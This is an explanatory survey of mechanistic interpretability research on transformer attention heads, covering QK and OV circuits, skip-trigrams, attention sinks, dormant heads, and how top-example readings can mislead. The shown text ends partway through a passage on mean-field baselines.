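# Attention heads that respond to particular phrases, and how their behaviour is described

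## What it means for an attention head to respond to a phrase

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and a large model contains hundreds or thousands of such heads. Some contribute at almost every word, and others only in particular contexts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) describes a head in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 that helps to predict "as" after "as early" but not after "such". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by their internal parts, summarise a head like this with a phrase-level description, a statement of the phrases or contexts in which the head is active.

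Most of the detailed work on such descriptions concerns small or older models, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and a finding about one model's heads may not hold for another's. The statement "this head is active on this phrase" is also ambiguous, even before any experiment, because both "active" and "phrase" have more than one reasonable definition. Understanding why requires knowing what a head computes.

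### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, often including the preceding space, while rarer words may be split into several. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. So the same phrase can reach the model as different token sequences.

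The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position that every later component reads and adds to. In a standard layer, the attention heads add their outputs first, then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can study one head's contribution separately.

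An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with its input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function $\sigma$, and adds that multiple of its output weights:

$$\text{neuron's contribution} = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Some neurons, called next-token neurons, have a $w_{\text{out}}$ that points towards the vector of a single vocabulary token. A strongly active "as" neuron, for example, makes "as" more likely to come next. A head can therefore favour a token directly, by adding a vector that raises the token's logit, or indirectly, by adding a vector that lies along the input weights of such a neuron in the same layer or a later one.

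### One head, step by step

The position that the head is updating is the query position, $i$, and each position it may attend to is a key position, $j$. In the models discussed here, $j$ is never later than $i$, because the model cannot use later tokens. The head then does the following.

1. It multiplies the stream at the query position by a matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the stream at every key position by another to get keys, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
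2. It scores each key position by a scaled dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

4. It forms a value vector at every key position, $W_V x_j$, takes the sum of these vectors weighted by $a_{ij}$, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at the query position:

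$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ from one query position sum to one. They are the head's attention pattern.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these steps separate into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only where the head attends, and only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is called the QK circuit. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ affect only what the head writes once it attends, again through their product, $W_O W_V$, which is called the OV circuit. To illustrate this independence, they imagined running a model without MLP layers once, recording all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the only non-linear part was the choice of where to attend.

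### Skip-trigrams and "keep in bay"

Elhage and colleagues worked mainly on toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, the stream that a head reads is still just the token embeddings (positions aside), so both circuits become large tables over the vocabulary. The QK table holds a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV table holds, for each earlier token, the change in every next-token logit if the head attends to it. Large entries in the two tables combine to make a skip-trigram, a pattern "A ... B, then C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. The researchers found, for instance, "Israel ... K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Many of the entries were plain copying, with C the same token as A.

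In their best-known example, a single head can help to predict "mind" after "keep ... in" and "bay" after "keep ... at". To do so, it must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its output must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". But the vector it moves, $W_O W_V x_{\text{keep}}$, does not depend on the current token, which only scales it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and that the vector at full weight adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay".

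| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| "at" | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The head supports "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also supports "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". No choice of weights avoids this, since the ratio between the two columns is the same in every row. Elhage and colleagues write the restriction as $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where one factor depends on the earlier and current tokens, the other depends on the earlier and next tokens, and neither depends on all three. They call the unwanted combinations bugs and report seeing them often, though they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall. Other parts of the network can correct the error. In a one-layer model, for example, the embedding of "in" has a direct path to the logits that can raise "mind" relative to "bay".

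Extra layers do not remove the restriction on the head itself. The vector at "keep" depends only on "keep" and the tokens before it, so the head still cannot write different things from that position depending on whether "in" or "at" follows. In a deeper model, however, an MLP after the head can combine the information that "keep" appeared earlier with the information that the current token is "in". Earlier layers also add context to the queries and keys of later heads. When a later head forms its query at "early", the residual stream there may already contain the information that the previous token was "as". Such a head can respond to a phrase of several words while giving nearly all its attention to one of them.

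A description faithful to the head's weights would have to include "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", which hardly anyone writes, as well as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Someone who sees the head at work in the two common phrases will naturally describe it as a head for those two idioms.

### Competition for attention

Because the weights sum to one, a token's share depends on every other score as well as its own. If "keep" scores 4 from the current position and nine other tokens score 0, the exponentials are $e^4 \approx 54.6$ for "keep" and 1 for each of the others, so "keep" receives $54.6/63.6 \approx 0.86$ of the attention. Adding a token with a score of 5, whose exponential is about 148.4, raises the total to about 212 and lowers the share of "keep" to 0.26. The head now attends to "keep" much less, even though "keep", the current token and the score between them are unchanged.

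A longer text can have a similar effect even without a strong competitor. If there are 200 other tokens instead of nine, each with a score of 0, "keep" gets an attention weight of about 0.21.

A table of skip-trigrams therefore leaves out behaviour that can be useful to the model. Imagine texts of four letters whose third letter is always Q, where T follows "AC" and "BD", and F follows "AD" and "BC". Neither of the first two letters predicts the fourth on its own, so no sum of skip-trigram effects can predict it, but two heads together can. One head gives B its highest attention score and writes nothing when it attends to B. If there is no B, it attends to C and writes T, or attends to D and writes F. The other head treats A in the same way, but writes F for C and T for D. Each head depends on the absence of a token, which a list of the phrases it responds to would not reveal. Friedman, Bhaskar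 and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give this kind of suppression its own category, the absence rule.

### Induction heads, and attention parked on the first token

Some heads respond to repetition, whichever words are repeated. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" the head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises its logit. This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each position. The key at "ley" then encodes that the previous token was "urs", the query at the new "urs" matches that key, and the OV circuit copies the token at the matched position. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens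 repeated three times, where knowing which words go together could not help, and the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

When the current token has not occurred before, the head has nothing to copy. Its attention weights must still sum to one, and in the models of Elhage and colleagues the attention goes to the first token in the text. Many heads in other models do the same, and researchers call the position that receives this spare attention an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that at the end of inputs 4,096 tokens long, the first token often receives more than half of the attention in every layer but the bottom two. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in Llama 3.1 405B the first token receives almost 80 per cent of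 the attention on a typical prompt.

Attending to the first token changes little, because the value vector at that position is usually small. Barbero and colleagues show this for a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when it is the previous token and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest. They compare the head to an if-else statement whose "else" branch does almost nothing. The small remaining effect may still matter, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images together with text, cites work arguing that the attention sink encodes global information that affects the output.

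*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points to the rule against using later tokens to explain why heads attend to the first token. Every position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector does not vary with the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token can be an ordinary word rather than a special start marker.

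In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a simple task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model that does this with small enough error must use the first token as an attention sink, placing nearly all its attention there at every non-trigger position. Roughly, if attention away from the trigger fell on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but the head needs those same vectors to form the average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only a sink in at least one layer at some position. The result also depends on softmax, since Ran-Milo constructs a solution without a sink for a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one. The task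 is artificial, but a head that acts on a rare phrase and should otherwise have little effect is in much the same situation.

### What counts as active

The most obvious way to define an active head is by its attention pattern, counting it as active when it attends strongly to some token. Researchers who use this definition have to exclude the first token or specify which token the attention should reach, because a head at rest attends very strongly to the first token. The attention weight also doesn't measure the size of the vector that the head moves from the attended token.

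A second definition uses the size of the head's output. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes very little. To find which earlier tokens the output comes from, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of the vector the head moves from it. This measure can rank tokens in the opposite order from attention weight alone. Suppose the competitor that scored 5 in the example above is the first token, with a weight of 0.70 and a vector of length 0.1, while "keep" has a weight of 0.26 and a vector of length 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.07, and "keep" contributes one of length 0.52. The head is mostly at rest if judged by its attention weights, even though nearly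 all of its output comes from "keep".

A third definition counts a head as active if it pushes strongly on a chosen downstream neuron, since a large output may still be irrelevant to the prediction a researcher cares about. Neo and colleagues choose a next-token neuron and take the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights. On a given text, they call a head active if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean across heads. Unlike the other definitions, this one ties the head to a specific word. But "inactive" means only that the head does not stand out in exciting this one neuron. The head may still be exciting a different neuron or raising a logit directly.

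### What counts as a phrase

In the narrowest sense, a phrase is a fixed string, such as "as early as". It can also be a construction with a slot, such as "as ADJECTIVE as", which covers "as early as", "as high as" and combinations that nobody has written before. Sometimes a head responds to a topic or a kind of text rather than to any particular string. Guo and colleagues describe one such head, the twenty-sixth in the seventeenth layer of Llama 2-7B. Its attention spreads over many tokens in computer code from GitHub but stays on the first token in Wikipedia prose. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions clearly worse on the code and had minimal effect on the prose.

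These readings predict different behaviour. A head for the string "as early as" should be inactive at "as purple as", but a head for the construction should be active there. A head for a kind of text should keep contributing between the phrases that led someone to notice it. It also matters where the phrase ends. A head that helps to predict the second "as" acts at "early", before the phrase is complete, so it responds only to "as early".

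In the sentence "The results could arrive as late as Friday", an invented head at the position of "late" gives 0.65 of its attention to the first token, 0.30 to the first "as" and the rest to other words. The vector it moves from "as" is long, so its total output is well above its usual size, but that output is almost at right angles to the input weights of the "as" neuron. The head counts as active if we measure the size of its output. It counts as inactive if we measure its push on the "as" neuron, or if we require half of its attention to fall on some token other than the first. The description "active on the string as early as" predicts no activity here, which is wrong by output size but right by the other two measures. "Active on as ADJECTIVE as" and "active in text about schedules" both predict activity, which is right only by output size, so this sentence gives no reason to prefer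 one over the other.

All of this assumes that a head has one function. The names researchers give heads encourage this assumption. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists about forty kinds, from previous-token heads to "letter movers". But a polysemantic head performs several unrelated functions in different contexts, so a description based on one context can be accurate there and useless elsewhere. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with a description that is too narrow. If a head described as responding to "as early as" turns out to respond to every "as ADJECTIVE as" phrase, it has one function and the description needs widening. If it also helps to close brackets in computer code, no description of a single function will cover both behaviours.

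## What the texts with the strongest attention show

Researchers usually arrive at a phrase-level description of a head by reading examples. In the oldest version, they run a large collection of text through the model and record where the head attends in every sentence. They then keep the sentences with the highest attention weights, called the head's top examples, and name what those sentences have in common.

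### GPT-2 on Wikipedia

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They drew 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles in English Wikipedia, which was not part of GPT-2's training data. They ignored attention to the first token, which took 57 per cent of all attention on average and over 97 per cent in some heads. They then ranked the sentences by the largest single weight left in each:

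$$\text{score} = \max_{1 < j \le i} a_{ij}$$

One strong link between two tokens is enough to put a sentence at the top, whatever the head does in the rest of it.

The paper prints examples for three heads. Head 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from zero. Head 10.10 links acronyms to the phrases they stand for. GPT-2 splits "AMSA" into "AM" and "SA", and at "AM" the head attends to "Safety" in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority". So it attends to the word whose initial comes next, which is useful for predicting the next token.

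Head 11.2 links a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia" and "Amman, Jordan". Head 11.10 links the end of a noun phrase to its head noun, the noun that the rest of the phrase describes. In "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it attends from "Germany" to "prospects". Vig and Belinkov suggest that this helps the model predict the following verb, whose subject is "prospects" rather than "Germany".

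Other heads picked out dates, passive verbs, nicknames or paired punctuation. Vig and Belinkov say that most heads captured several types of pattern, but they don't report how many each head captured or how often each type occurred. The label "acronym head" may therefore describe most of what head 10.10 does or only a small part of it.

### Attention does not show the effect

The purposes these descriptions give for heads are guesses, because attention weights come from the QK circuit alone, and a head's effect on the prediction also depends on its OV circuit.

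Head 11.10 is a good example because other researchers later studied its output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In these sentences, head 11.10 attends to a name and lowers that name's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe the behaviour more generally, based mainly on a detailed study of a similar head, 10.7. When earlier layers favour a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and makes it less likely.

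This is hard to reconcile with the guess about verbs, because making "prospects" less likely would do little to help the model choose "appeared". Perhaps the head does something different in long noun phrases. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works from the weights, confirms that head 11.10 suppresses names but also attributes many other relations to it. Or earlier layers may have favoured "prospects" at that point, though it would be an odd word there. The top examples are not enough to decide between these explanations, because the attention weights would look the same whether the head raised or lowered the token's logit.

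### A threshold instead of a ranking

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, started with the weights of GPT-2 small and looked for heads whose output could influence where head 9.9 attends. Head 9.9 copies earlier tokens into the prediction. Heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 stood out, and earlier work had not connected them with copying. To see what these four heads respond to, the researchers ran them on web documents and read the contexts in which a head gave at least half of its attention to one token.

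A threshold of one half includes many contexts that a top-ten list would leave out, but it still excludes those where attention is spread across many tokens. Merullo and colleagues could not interpret head 6.2 in this way because its attention was too diffuse. A head that gives 0.2 of its attention to each of five tokens never reaches the threshold, but it may still write a large vector.

Head 8.3 was easier to interpret. It often seemed to attend to a token that could plausibly come next. In a sentence that mentions negotiating with David and giving him some money, it attends from the later word "allow" back to "him". Merullo and colleagues tested this guess on 84 constructed pairs, in which a text mentions a noun and then a verb that either suits it or does not. After "I see the pork", the head should attend to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking". On average, the head gave the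 noun about 35 per cent of its attention when the verb suited the noun and about 5 per cent when it did not.

There is decent evidence for where head 8.3 attends, but not much for what this attention achieves. The head does not copy tokens itself, scoring 0 per cent on a copying test where head 9.9 scored 100 per cent. If it instead influences where head 9.9 attends, adding a large multiple of head 8.3's main output direction to the residual stream should change that attention. When Merullo and colleagues tried this, head 9.9's average attention to the token in question rose only from 9 to 12 per cent, and the effect varied from one example to the next. They draw no strong conclusion from the result.

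### The top of the ranking is an unusual place

Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the expansion of an acronym in 50 sentences, and 0.40 to an opening bracket in 10,000 others. In total, the brackets receive 4,000 units of attention and the acronym expansions receive 47.5, but the 50 sentences with the strongest attention all contain acronyms.

Competition between tokens also distorts the ranking. A token that scores 8 against 99 others at 0 gets an attention weight of 0.968, while a token that scores 7 against nine others at 0 gets 0.992, so the weaker match ranks higher because it has fewer competitors. Since no weight can exceed 1, the top texts are often separated by differences this small, which may have little to do with how well the phrase matches.

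The best measurements of how much is missed by looking only at the strongest activations concern neurons in an image classifier. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed neurons from ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how its accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then calculated what share of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

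| Images included, by activation | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images matter about nine times as much as an average 15, but they still account for almost none of the total. What a neuron responds to can also change at lower activations. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) supports this by showing that blocking only the range of activations tied to a concept disturbed other concepts less than blocking the whole neuron did.

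Attention heads may not follow the same curve, and the one comparable figure for a head is less extreme. McDougall and colleagues ranked next-token predictions by how much head 10.7 improved them, and the top 5 per cent accounted for half of the head's total benefit. But 5 per cent of a corpus is far more text than the handful of sentences a person reads, and the other half of the benefit lies outside it. Finding out what the head does there requires counts over unselected text.

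### The interpretability illusion

Top examples also depend strongly on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) when they looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers, taken from the final layer at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They use "neuron" to mean one of these numbers, not a unit of an MLP layer.

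Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one corpus would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but their description would have depended on which corpus they used.

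To see whether this was typical, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the question-answering passages, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then read sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set, and noted any property the sentences shared. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of the 768 numbers), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

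| Sentences in the set | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences seldom have the patterns found in the top examples. But random directions produced these patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

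They give three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with a shared subject. That subject often has nothing to do with the direction itself, and it changes from one corpus to another. The researchers checked this by comparing distances, and sets with a pattern looked more like close neighbours than sets without one. The difference was clear across all the corpora combined, but not in every corpus separately.

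The third cause is the annotators. One of them recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers split each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased. Within one corpus, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It held across all four corpora for only 1.9 per cent, still far more than chance would produce.

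### From BERT neurons to attention heads

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test attention heads, so any conclusion about heads is an inference from their results. The result for random directions seems to carry over least, because a head is a component with its own weights and must be doing something even if its description is wrong, whereas a random direction plays no particular part in the model. A head also offers more to check. The annotators could use any property of a whole sentence as the pattern, such as its subject or length, but an attention weight links two particular tokens, and fewer descriptions will fit both tokens in ten such pairs.

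The results also depend on the corpus, because a head can only show a response to phrases that the corpus contains. Wikipedia contains many organisation names followed by acronyms in brackets. Vig and Belinkov warned that their sentences all had an encyclopedic style and that dialogue or song lyrics might give different results. The Llama 2-7B head that is active in computer code is mostly dormant in Wikipedia prose, so a study that used only Wikipedia could miss its function. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified heads 10.10 and 11.2 again using sentences about Mary and John. They classed both as backup name movers, which copy a name into the prediction when the heads that normally do so are removed. This role involves neither acronyms nor place names. The two accounts may describe parts of one broader function, but nobody would have reached the second from the Wikipedia examples.

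People reading attention patterns are also as likely as the BERT annotators to see what they expect. The head nouns in the three printed examples for head 11.10, "prospects", "notion" and "success", are all abstract, so "attends to an abstract noun at the start of a long subject" fits as well as "attends to the head noun". Vig and Belinkov suggest that head 11.2 helps to name the state or country after the comma, but one of their three examples reads "born in Towson, as well as", where no state or country follows. The example supports the description of where the head attends but not the suggested purpose. Someone who already has that purpose in mind can easily count it as a third example in its favour.

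Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For attention heads, it would also help to have annotators read the top examples mixed with random contexts, without knowing which are which. Neither step corrects for basing the interpretation only on the texts with the strongest attention.

### Why researchers still begin here

The procedure needs only one run over a corpus to collect the attention weights of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, with no labels or further training. It also requires no hypothesis, so a list of top examples can reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, such as the link between "AM" and "Safety". Wang and colleagues instead began with a chosen task, and a search of that kind finds only the heads that matter for the task.

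Some of the resulting guesses hold up. Vig and Belinkov noticed, from a single sentence, that head 8.6 attends to items in lists. Five years later, Merullo and colleagues found the same head active in lists across ordinary web text, where it attends to items already mentioned. They also had evidence that it steers a later head away from repeating those items. The early reading was right about where the head attends but didn't explain what the attention was for. For head 8.3, reading the contexts suggested a hypothesis that was then tested on 84 constructed pairs. In both cases, the support for the hypothesis came from evidence other than the examples that suggested it.

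### Mining whole attention maps

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used no hand-picked examples in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on Java programs. They treated each attention pattern over a 256-token text as an image, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. They trained a vision model on 72 million of these images to fill in hidden parts, then used its internal representation to group similar images. Each head contributed about 110,000 images from eleven tasks, including one with random tokens as input.

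The method avoids the bias towards extremes because its images are not limited to those with the strongest attention. The groups correspond to shapes such as diagonal lines, vertical stripes and squares, most of which disappeared when the input was random tokens. Some heads produced many different groups, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. This agrees with Vig and Belinkov's remark about several patterns per head. However, the number of groups is not the number of functions, because the method puts similar squares of different sizes into separate groups, for example.

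The project changes little for phrase-level descriptions. A vertical stripe means that many positions attend to one token, but the image does not record which token, so two heads with identical stripes may respond to unrelated words. A head that responds only at "as early" would appear as one bright cell among almost 33,000 and could easily be missed. The results also come only from Java, at one fixed length. The images do carry some information about the model's performance, since a classifier using only the groups could tell correct completions from incorrect ones with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50. Katzy and colleagues present the method as a way to choose heads for closer study that takes little computation, and they state that it identifies patterns without explaining them.

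## How heads behave over ordinary, unselected text

To describe what a head does outside its top examples, researchers can sample random text and try to explain the head's behaviour at every position, including those where it does almost nothing.

### Five million rows from one head

In 2023, researchers studied head 1.4 of a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier work had found that, within a single prompt, the head attended to the few tokens just before the current one at some positions and behaved as an induction head at others. To see what else it did, the researchers drew 5,000 prompts at random from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. The prompts gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each query position.

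A row was assigned to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the attention. "Previous" meant attention to a few preceding tokens, and "inactive" meant attention to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Another category covered a mix of previous-token attention and induction. Rows that fitted none of these were labelled "unknown".

"Previous" was the most common category overall, followed by "inactive" and "unknown", but the proportions varied greatly with the current token. In code, a single token can stand for a line break plus the spaces that indent the next line. For line breaks followed by three spaces or by seven, about 87 per cent of the rows were unknown. In many of these rows, the head attended from one line break to another with deeper indentation. The researchers believed this pattern explained most of the unknown rows for these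 two tokens, but they had no rule for detecting it and so could not count it.

The unknown share is hard to interpret because the 95 per cent rule is strict. A row with 0.90 of its attention on the previous token and 0.10 on an unrelated word would fail it, though "attends to the previous token" describes that row quite well. The rule also does not explain why the head attends more to some nearby tokens than to others. In one example, the head attended from "dict" mostly to the three tokens just before it, "collections", "." and "default". That counts as "previous", but "collections" received more attention than the two tokens closer to "dict".

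### Redirecting the head's attention

To test whether these patterns affected the model's predictions, the researchers built prompts that resembled code from the training data and had an obvious next token. They made one set for induction, one for attention to a deeper indentation and one for attention to the previous token. They then replaced the head's attention pattern at one position with one that put all the attention on the first token.

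| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top predictions, before and after | Average probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

In the previous-token result, the probability of the correct token fell by more than half. The effect looks mild if we count only top predictions, because in most of those prompts the correct token had enough of a lead to remain the top prediction.

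The effect also depended on position. When the researchers redirected the head's attention at other positions in the induction prompts, the probability of the correct token fell by less than 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 at the position where the head was doing induction. In the other two sets, redirecting it at any position other than the key one made a negligible difference. This ties the effect to the attention pattern the researchers had described, not merely to the head's presence.

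The researchers designed the prompts to bring out the three behaviours, so the results provide little evidence of how often each one matters in ordinary text. The 120 induction prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, since they used only three pairs of tokens to copy. The behaviours may overlap too. The induction and indentation prompts both tested the head at a line break with indentation, so a single tendency to attend to related line breaks might contribute to both behaviours. This remains possible because the researchers made little progress in working out how the head's weights produced the patterns. Head 1.4 is a good candidate for a polysemantic head, but estimates of how many such heads GPT-2 small contains rely on a different method, which sorts a head's output into features.

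### Why a head learns to rest

Head 1.4 was inactive in many rows, and the Llama 2-7B head that responds to computer code is inactive on most Wikipedia prose. Guo and colleagues explain how training could produce a head like this, using a model small enough to analyse fully. The model has one layer, with one attention head and one MLP, and learns to predict sequences of characters.

Most characters in these sequences follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, so the model can predict the next character from the current one alone. The exceptions are the characters that come after the triggers "t", "e" and the space. Each of these repeats the character before the trigger, so "he" is followed by another "h".

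After training, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token nearly everywhere else. Guo and colleagues removed the head and the MLP one at a time and found that the head had learned the copying and the MLP had learned the letter pairs. Without the head, the model did worse than chance after triggers but as well as before on ordinary characters. Without the MLP, its predictions for ordinary characters fell to near chance, but those after triggers stayed much better than chance.

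At an ordinary character, then, anything the head writes is likely to make a good prediction worse. Guo and colleagues express this in a simplified version of the model, where the logits at an ordinary character are

$$\log p + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,e_k$$

The first term is the MLP's prediction, which is already correct. The second term is what the head adds by attending to the start token, where $\alpha$ is the attention score of that token and $\beta$ is the vector that the head moves from it. The last term comes from the other $M$ characters, which all have an attention score of 0. Here $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ occurs, $\xi_k$ is how strongly the head promotes that character when attending to it, and $e_k$ is a vector that affects only the logit of $k$.

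If $M$ is 50 and $\alpha$ is 3, the ordinary characters together receive about 71 per cent of the attention. If $\alpha$ rises to 8, they receive less than 2 per cent, and the last term almost vanishes. Training therefore raises $\alpha$ as long as $\beta$ does little harm. Once most of the attention goes to the start token, $\beta$ is added almost in full at every ordinary character, so training also pushes $\beta$ towards a vector that raises every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. These changes reinforce each other, because making $\beta$ less harmful allows $\alpha$ to rise further, which in turn strengthens the pressure to make $\beta$ harmless.

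Guo and colleagues proved each half of this process with the other held fixed. They also predicted that the process would stop without softmax, because the head could then attend to nothing. When they replaced softmax with a function that allows zero attention everywhere, the small model learned the task and its head did not develop a sink.

Saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model with public training records, are consistent with the account. The average attention of the layer-24 heads to the first token and the full stop rose early in training to between 0.9 and 1, and the value vectors at those tokens shrank as training went on. The main test used only the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", but measurements on 128 short Wikipedia extracts gave similar results.

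This explains why heads go dormant, but not what makes a particular head active. Guo and colleagues chose the code head, number 16.25, as their main example because the condition for its activity was easy to state. The conditions for other heads were less clear. Head 16.28 was more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 16.20 was active on some inputs and dormant on others, with no visible difference between the two sources. Even for the code head, "active in code" describes where the text comes from more than what causes the activity. GitHub files differ from encyclopedia articles in punctuation, indentation and repetition, and comparing the two sources does not show which of these the head responds to.

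### Predicting a head from the tokens present

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) set a baseline for every position in a text, which is a finer way to study context than sorting text by source. The baseline predicts a head's output using only which tokens the text contains and how the head treats those tokens on average. They call whatever it fails to predict context-specific.

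They first run the model over about 2 million tokens of web text and record two averages for each head. One is $W_{st}$, the average attention that the head gives to token $t$ when the current token is $s$ and $t$ is somewhere in the text. The other is $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head would move from $t$. In a new text $X$, the predicted attention to each token is its average, rescaled so that the weights sum to one, and the predicted output follows from it:

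$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}} \qquad\qquad \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_t\, \mu_t$$

These formulas assume that each token occurs only once. Suppose the current token is "early", and the text so far contains only a start token, "as" and "early". If the head's average attention from "early" to these three is 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, rescaling the averages to sum to 1 gives predictions of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the head gives "as" 0.60 of its attention in this text, that is 0.35 more than the baseline predicts.

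Adler and colleagues then compare the predicted output with the real output $z$ by the angle between them. Their measure, the mean-field deviation, is $1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The difference between the vectors also splits exactly into two parts:

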